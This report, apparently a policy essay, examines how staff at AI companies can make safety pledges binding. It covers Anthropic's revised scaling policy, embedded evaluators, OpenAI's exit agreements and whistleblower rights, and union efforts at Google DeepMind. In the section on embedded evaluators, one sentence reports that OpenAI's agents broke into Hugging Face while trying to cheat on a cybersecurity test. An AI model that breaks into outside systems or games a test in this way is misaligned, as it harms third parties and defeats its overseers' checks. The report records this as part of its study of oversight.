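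These reasons are serious, and Williams and Freund, who were at first rather negative about the new version, largely accept them. They add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. But a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

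The old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it kept under version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 original. The policy worked best where its requirements were practical to meet, and it was never tested on whether it would stop a valuable model.

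### Who could change the pledge, and what it cost

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust cannot veto changes. These rules were the same in versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the policy.

No outsider had a contract that would let them enforce the pledge. Employees could report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer was to check about once a year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures. Neither the employees nor the reviewer could force the company to pause or to keep the pledge in its policy.

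The change visibly damaged trust in Anthropic. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. The same discussion includes a concession that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. The loss of trust also matters to staff, because those who had defended the policy to outsiders had put their own credibility behind it, and they had no vote on the change.

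There is little sign that dropping the pause pledge cost Anthropic money. The company was briefly worth $2 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026. Its value might have been different if it had kept the pledge, but investors clearly did not abandon the company.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that some changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations outside the listed ones, and gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of staff entitled to see unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, but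 staff who see only a redacted report are less able to notice what it leaves out.

It also revised its threshold for automated research in July. Under the new wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. There is a reasonable case for this, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the company was redefining its own threshold while outsiders were arguing about whether it was close to crossing it.

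In late November, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He also wrote of "costly delays", although the company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). So a company can pause without having promised to, and shareholders may not punish it. But the executives who chose to pause can also choose when to end it, and they may choose differently if a rival gets ahead.

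### Giving somebody else the power to enforce

A company could sign a contract with an outside body, such as a non-profit, promising to complete certain tests before each release. The outside body could sue if the company broke the promise. DeepMind's experience suggests that this body should not work for the company or depend on it for money, and that it needs regular information.

The contract would also need to specify a remedy, because a non-profit would struggle to prove that a skipped test had cost it anything. The dockworkers' agreement of 1960 fixed in advance the sum owed for a stoppage. American courts generally enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if they are a penalty. An order to complete the test before release might therefore be more useful than money, if a court would grant one in time. The two sides could still agree to cancel the contract,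 so staff would need to care who runs the non-profit.

A company's charter is harder to change than its policies. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, most charter changes need approval from both the board and the shareholders, and the charter can also require separate consent from the holders of a particular class of shares. An outside body that held those shares could block any attempt to weaken a safety rule in the charter.

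The rule would have to be specific, because directors with a general duty to benefit humanity can decide that their next release benefits humanity. It is easiest to add before a company lists its shares, when only founders and a few investors need to agree, and Anthropic's staff have missed that opportunity.

**Undertakings to a state.** OpenAI made commitments to two attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. It was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charitable assets and could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

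- OpenAI's non-profit keeps the power to appoint the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the non-profit's board can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

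This arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's pledge because an outside official can take the company to court. The attorneys general could ask for so much because OpenAI wanted their consent, much as the New York publishers had wanted the printers' consent to automate. Staff can contribute at such moments even without a veto. For example, former OpenAI employees were among those who urged the attorneys general to keep the non-profit in control.

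The arrangement still has weak points. Most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who can halt a release are close to those who want it. Advance notice gives Delaware time to object, but not a right to refuse. The attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they can act only on what they find out.

**Outside audits.** An auditor checks whether a company followed its rules, so a company that can rewrite those rules can weaken them and still pass. California's SB 53 has this problem because large developers write the safety frameworks it requires them to publish and follow. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. A company cannot cancel these audits, and its rivals in the state face the same requirement. But 2028 is also OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, so the audits may begin just as staff lose their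 leverage.

Congress could also override state rules through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

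The case for embedded evaluators is that outsiders have usually tested a model too late, when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and depend on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, cites the July incident, which testing the final model could not have caught. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

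Anthropic has made a substantial start. By 15 October it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a less convincing choice because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should hold this role.

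OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less if staff won't talk to them. Automation could cause the same problem more gradually, as evaluators have fewer people to interview and rely more on records produced by AI systems.

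On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them good choices and welcomes the work, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. By the end of November, Anthropic had partly carried out its pledge and OpenAI had begun a weaker version.

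Evaluators with good access can publicise information that a company would rather not emphasise. Without METR's study of Anthropic, the public would have had only the company's word that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

However, publishing a finding does not by itself stop a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company can also stop inviting the evaluators back.

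Evaluators would achieve more if somebody could penalise the company for what they found. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $50 million, and outsiders discover the omission one time in five. Leaving reputation aside, the penalty must exceed $250 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. If embedded evaluators discover it four times in five, a penalty of just over $62.5 million is enough. Without a penalty, better detection can deter the company only through the risk of embarrassment.

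### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it does not break the law. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The accord encouraged more companies to accept outside scrutiny in principle, but it may also have made a weaker promise easier to defend. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Staff who want employee-level access for evaluators should get a written commitment from their own company that sets a date and defines access, because the accord's general language gives them little to cite.

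### The case against rigid commitments

Even people who want AI companies to be careful have reason to worry about commitments that are hard to change, partly because tests go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a requirement for its board to approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also moved from comprehensive testing every three months to every six, after finding that frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A contract that fixed the 2023 tests for ten years could have forced staff to spend their time on measurements that were no longer very informative.

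Williams and Freund describe three choices that Anthropic had if it could not meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind its rivals, use the pledge's exception and claim that the extra risk was small, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a pledge in place that the company won't follow. They also acknowledge that breaking a clear pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have sent a credible warning. A report in which the company admits to a high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect.

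Flexible goals can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company was almost three months early in meeting a non-binding goal to build a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. But the company says it already had a promising technical approach, and it judged the result itself. Meeting the goal also did not require it to give up a product.

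A fairly good solution to the problem of outdated tests is to specify who decides and leave the choice of tests open. A company could commit to releasing a model only after an outside body accepts its argument that the model is safe enough, and the two could choose the best available tests each time. The commitment could still be changed for a good reason, but only with that body's consent. Anthropic's Trust already approves the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, and giving the Trust a veto over changes to the policy would be a modest further step.

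A commitment could also depend on what rivals do, as Anthropic's now does, but with someone else deciding whether the conditions are met. Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead and whether its rivals are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. If both companies consented, METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could tell each whether the other had met an agreed standard without revealing how, which would give each less reason to assume the worst about the other.

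Short, fixed delays are easier to keep. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Two weeks gives people time to examine the model, though it won't make an unsafe model safe, and a company can wait that long even in a close race. A waiting period is therefore a good candidate for an enforceable contract.

Only a rule that covers every developer can remove the competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on self-improving AI, and control the overall pace of development. The legislation would not solve the problem of foreign developers, which he wants to address through talks with China and export controls. Passing it would also take time that staff may not have. Until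 then, staff could ask their company to put an outside body in charge of changes to its safety policy, and to give that body the evaluators' reports and a contract it can enforce in court.

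## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company. It withdrew that term within a week of the first press report. The episode shows what staff can win through publicity and how much of it they can keep.

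### How the agreements worked

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main terms. Departing staff promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke either promise was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. The ban on disparagement had no end date and covered even criticism based only on public facts.

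From 2019 OpenAI also threatened departing employees' vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Vox obtained a separation letter that gave them 60 days to sign or lose those shares. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee took legal advice and still refused to sign, the company told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would keep his equity but might never be able to sell it.

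OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they already had in exchange for signing its exit agreements. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back that equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause made the other terms more effective. A departing employee could not easily find out whether anyone else had refused, and outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval. The LessWrong post estimates that over 500 people may have signed, but the estimate is based on an incomplete list of former staff, and OpenAI did not offer everyone the agreement.

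A former employee who had moved to METR commented under the post that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The agreement could still keep people quiet, because few would risk their savings to test it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he did not yet know what he would say. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He was still not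 entirely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he could mention the agreement, which people who had signed could not do without breaking it. Six days after his comment, Piper (2024) described the terms in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication, and its promise not to cancel anyone's vested equity covered his. He could not have counted on that when he refused, and most people would not risk most of their wealth for the right to make a criticism they had not yet thought of.

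### How OpenAI backed down

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign an exit agreement. Sources close to the company said this was a change of policy. The next day, 18 May, Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision.

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. The papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could sell shares. Altman was responsible for those clauses, though his signature doesn't prove he had read them. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to withdraw the threat and the ban on criticism.

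Vox's sources described an uproar among current staff. Many expected to earn most of their pay in equity, and they would face the same documents when they left. OpenAI had also just lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. One of them, Jan Leike, had publicly criticised the company's safety culture.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the company had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier, so it might have changed the provision even without publicity. But that spring a company representative was still telling a departing employee to sign the exit agreement within seven days. Publicity probably made the change faster and broader.

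### What OpenAI gave up

| Concession | Who benefited | Form | Could OpenAI reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancellation of vested equity | All former employees, whether or not they had signed | A written notice to each person and a public statement | With difficulty, because it had made the promise in writing |
| Release from the ban on criticism and from a ban on soliciting staff or business | Former employees, unless the ban on criticism was mutual | A written notice, with wording that varied | With difficulty if the notice said "releasing", more easily if it only said OpenAI did not intend to enforce |
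| Removal of the ban on criticism from standard exit paperwork | Future leavers | A change to a company template | Yes, for people who had not yet left, unless a law prevented it |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees, except those with mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. There is a case for this exception, since releasing only the employee would leave OpenAI bound by its own promise. But the exception kept some of the people who knew most bound by their clauses. In comments on the LessWrong post, Piper said it applied to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably to Anthropic's leaders who had come from OpenAI.

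Only five people had publicly reported their release when the post appeared, but Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed beforehand all told her they were free, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, except under mutual clauses. Some people who had signed earlier had to ask to be released. According to one commenter, others might have stayed quiet because the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the secrecy clause. The commenter had therefore asked OpenAI for permission to mention the release.

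The notices also left some legal doubt. The former employee at METR pointed out that the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, and OpenAI had sent an email. A court might well hold the company to a written release that somebody had relied on, but a document signed by both sides would have been safer.

In May an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change", but did not promise them equal access to share sales. In June, CNBC reported, the company changed its policy and said that current and former employees could take part in tender offers on equal terms. But it kept its confidentiality agreements, which limited what people could reveal even after they were free to criticise the company.

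### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so the company's concession in May had not made its staff feel safe enough to sign openly.

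The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
- It will provide an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
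- It will let current and former employees raise concerns about risks with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes much further than what OpenAI had conceded, because it would sometimes protect a person who gave internal documents to a journalist. The signatories limited it by agreeing that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

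OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April but did not commit to the four principles in its statement. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported in July that whistleblowers from OpenAI had also filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. The rule can apply to private companies as well as listed ones.

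According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the complainants alleged that OpenAI's ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Chandni Shah of Reuters reported that they also alleged OpenAI made employees waive their right to federal financial awards for whistleblowers. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

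In August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. The SEC has not publicly announced any action on the complaint, and it has since become less likely to act. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says the SEC has given less priority to enforcing the rule.

Recent penalties have also been small. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that Foot Locker agreed that month to pay $148,000 over agreements that 148 former staff had signed, or $1,000 each. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for 500 agreements when it was worth about $80 billion. Even a successful complaint would have protected only reports to the SEC, and would not have given anyone a general right to warn the public.

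### What the companies have adopted since

In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it says had long existed internally. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as regulators, law enforcement or Congress, without notifying the company, and promises not to retaliate. The policy does not count journalists among these authorities, and it lists media leaks as misconduct. It also does not mention independent safety organisations, which the right-to-warn letter had asked companies to include.

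AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged this the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. But the general version covers people who work for OpenAI and does not mention former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories.

Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms. The removal began before the open letter appeared, so the scandal at OpenAI is a more likely cause than the letter. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its whistleblowing policy was not public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). By January 2026, according to AIWI, it had shared some details and promised to publish the whole policy.

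**Other companies.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also scores companies on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements allow safety reports. According to AIWI, Anthropic got 10 out of 10 in the January 2026 edition for explicitly stating that such agreements cannot prevent these reports. OpenAI and Google got 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had not disclosed any such protection. The scores don't show what each departing employee signs or whether a company with a zero silences people. According to their public statements, OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped the ban on criticism from their standard terms by 2026, but a negotiated settlement could still contain one.

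### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could copy a training method without paying for the research, and a hostile government could use stolen model weights. In a post introducing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) cites national security as a reason for forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected reports. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour stronger protection but agree that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take valuable secrets to competitors.

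The letter's signatories accepted this too, but they disagreed with the companies about what should happen when a warning depends on confidential evidence. Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI after learning that it released a model despite a bad result in a safety test. She can now say publicly that the company is reckless, and she can give the result to a regulator, if one has the power and expertise to act on it. But if she shows it to a journalist, she may break her confidentiality agreement, and without the test result the public cannot check her claim.

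Confidentiality agreements are probably a bigger obstacle than the ban on criticism was. The former employee at METR listed them first among the things that discourage criticism, followed by companies' informal power, such as their ability to collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues, and then researchers' wish to seem neutral. That is one person's view, but a ban on criticism restricts critics further only when they rely on information that is not already confidential.

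A reasonable compromise would let people disclose that a danger exists and how serious it is, but not technical details that would help someone copy the model or exploit the flaw. Someone would still have to decide which details those are, and if the company decides alone, it can classify embarrassing facts as secrets.

### How much became permanent

The releases that OpenAI sent to former employees are the most durable thing staff won. Each person can use their release as a defence in court, even if nobody else from the company supports them, so it should still work after automation has made OpenAI's researchers replaceable. But the releases will become less useful as these former employees' knowledge goes out of date. The public will need to hear from people who leave later, and the releases do not cover them.

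Employees who leave later depend on company templates and policies. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such contracts, and that any rival could propose similar ones. Legislators have begun to change the law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that California's SB 53 restricts some contracts that would silence AI staff. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates.

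European law already partly meets the letter's fourth principle, and OpenAI cannot remove that protection by editing its policy. According to an appendix to the policy, EU law can protect a public disclosure if, for example, an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. The protection also covers former employees, but the report must concern a possible breach of EU law.

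OpenAI gave way quickly partly because it was giving up little. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and suing a former employee over reasonable criticism would have looked terrible. The threat to cancel equity was also damaging its relationship with current staff, whom it needed to keep. OpenAI did not agree to let people publish confidential evidence, which would have been a much larger concession. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage, while the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

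Staff could still ask for more while their employers need them. They could ask a company to promise in every employment contract that it will never demand silence about safety in return for equity, the right to sell shares or severance pay. The company would then need each employee's consent to remove the promise, and employees could enforce it after they left. The contract could also name an independent organisation that may receive confidential evidence of danger. However, the company could offer new recruits a different contract once it no longer had to compete for them.

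## Union votes and open letters at AI companies in 2026

A union can set terms for a whole group, including people who join later, which an engineer negotiating alone cannot do. In 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London tried to get a union recognised, and employees of several AI companies signed open letters about military work and the pace of AI development.

### The vote at Google DeepMind

The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. In spring 2026, with Google close to a deal with the Pentagon, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Only CWU members took part, as Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google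 DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, so it is unknown how many of their colleagues agree. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of votes.

The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly for about 1,000 staff. Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This postponed a legal process that could force Google to recognise the unions, according to Muvija M's *Google refuse de reconnaître le syndicat britannique mais propose des négociations*. The talks failed, and John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it acted in good faith and listened to staff who want a union and staff who don't.

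On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December, so Google had not yet recognised the unions.

The committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, explains the rules for applications made since 30 October. At least 10% of the group must already belong to the union. If more than half belong, the committee can normally order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it holds one, and the union wins if most of those who vote say yes. Steinhorn puts the group at 1,200 people, and the organisers hope more than half will vote. If 600 did, 301 yes votes would be enough. The older rules also required yes votes from at least 40% of the group, which would have meant 480.

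A union that won with 301 votes would have recognition but a weak strike threat, because three-quarters of the group would not have voted for it. Losing would be worse, because the committee could not accept another application from the same unions for much the same group for three years. After a defeat in early 2027, the unions would have to wait until 2030, well after March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

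Another union, Prospect, has won the right to meet and recruit staff elsewhere in Google's British business (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. It does not require Google to bargain with Prospect.

### What DeepMind staff want

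The organisers want Google to end its work with the US and Israeli militaries. They also have three demands that would apply to future work:

- Google should promise not to build technology that is mainly meant to hurt people. This would bring back a commitment it made in 2018.
- It should set up an independent ethics body, which DeepMind's founders had already obtained on paper when they sold the company in 2014.
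- Each employee should have the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

Staff have considered holding "research strikes" if Google refuses. They would stop work likely to greatly improve Gemini, Google's main AI model. They would keep making minor updates so that managers didn't notice, according to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes.

Secrecy would keep the strikers from being identified, but a company that doesn't know about a strike has no reason to give in to it. The strikers would also lose legal protection. A British union must hold a ballot and notify the employer before industrial action, and employees who act without their union's backing generally cannot claim unfair dismissal. American law also does not protect employees who slow their work while drawing full pay. An open research strike, with a ballot and a stated demand, would put more pressure on Google and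 expose staff to less legal risk.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who helped organise the union drive, held a one-person "sick-out" after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October and said staff should have gone on strike this year, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Her resignation did produce a concession. Liguori revealed that DeepMind's contracts barred staff for life from criticising the company. Google then told employees that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and it reportedly stopped including the ban on speaking after departure in new recruits' contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Current staff want the clause removed from their contracts too. As with OpenAI's exit agreements,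 an amended contract would be harder to reverse than a promise not to enforce the old one.

### What American staff can bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are known as mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful topics, known as permissive subjects, but the other side can refuse to discuss them. The Supreme Court established this distinction in a 1958 case involving the manufacturer Borg-Warner. A union can lawfully strike over a mandatory subject but not to force agreement on a permissive one. Even on mandatory subjects, the employer has to bargain in good faith but does not have to agree.

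A 1981 case, *First National Maintenance*, suggests how American courts would treat a dispute over military customers. A cleaning firm had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the workers there. The Supreme Court held that the firm had to bargain over the effects on its workers but not over the decision itself. The court gave product design as an example of a decision that affects employment only indirectly. An AI company could argue that its choice of customers and its terms of use belong in the same category.

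The Act also excludes many senior people. It doesn't cover supervisors, who can, for example, hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or effectively recommend such action, using independent judgement. Courts also exclude managers, who make company policy or use their own discretion in carrying it out. A research lead who assigns work to four engineers may be a supervisor, and a scientist who helps decide which models to release may be a manager. These people would be particularly hard to replace, but the company could lawfully dismiss them for joining a strike.

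Automation could make this worse. If AI does most of the research and the remaining staff mainly decide what it should work on, their employer can argue that all of them are managers. In 1980 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from Yeshiva University, whose professors largely ran its academic affairs. Directing AI agents does not by itself make an engineer a supervisor, because the agents are not employees.

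### What British staff can bargain and strike over

In Britain, the subjects an employer must discuss differ from those staff can strike over. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else the two sides agree to include. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions asked Google for recognition on these three subjects, and that business strategy and corporate governance are apparently out of scope. Steinhorn's anonymous sources say that DeepMind is now making a similar argument. DeepMind seems to be right about what it can be forced to discuss, but staff may be able to strike over more than that.

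A union that calls a strike is asking people to break their employment contracts, and the employer can sue it unless there is a trade dispute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to one or more of these matters:

- terms and conditions of employment, or physical working conditions
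- hiring, dismissal or suspension, including suspension of someone's duties
- how work or duties are divided between workers
- discipline
- membership of a union
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiation or consultation on any of the above.

The list does not include moral objections to a customer. In 1977 BBC staff threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it could have become one if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. In 1982 Lord Cross, a judge in the House of Lords, cautioned that unions could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write their wishes into employment contracts.

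No court has ruled on the demands of DeepMind staff, so the answers below are predictions. The American column covers a hypothetical case in which Google staff in the United States make the same demands through a recognised union.

| Demand | Would an American employer have to bargain? | Would Google have to bargain under British statutory recognition? | Could British staff lawfully strike over it? |
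|---|---|---|---|
| End military contracts | Almost certainly not | No | Probably not |
| A no-harm commitment | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| An independent ethics body | Only if it dealt with matters such as discipline or work assignments | No | Perhaps, if it mainly heard employees' objections to their own work |
| An individual right to refuse work | Probably | No | Probably, if the dispute is mainly about employees' duties |

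The right to refuse has the best chance because it concerns what an employer can order staff to do and whether it can punish them for refusing. But the organisers have said publicly that they want to end Google's military contracts. Google could quote those statements in court as evidence that a strike over the right to refuse was really about its customers. The union would have a stronger case if the right covered any serious moral objection and the union could show that managers had already assigned people to work they objected to.

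Google can still agree to any of the four demands voluntarily. British staff might also get concessions by striking over pay and settling when Google gives way on ethics, but the pay dispute would have to be genuine.

### The open letters

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused unless it got guarantees that its models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court.

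Early in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Lovely reports nearly 1,000 signatures from Google and over 100 from OpenAI, while Clubic gives a combined total of nearly 1,000. In a separate letter that spring, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work.

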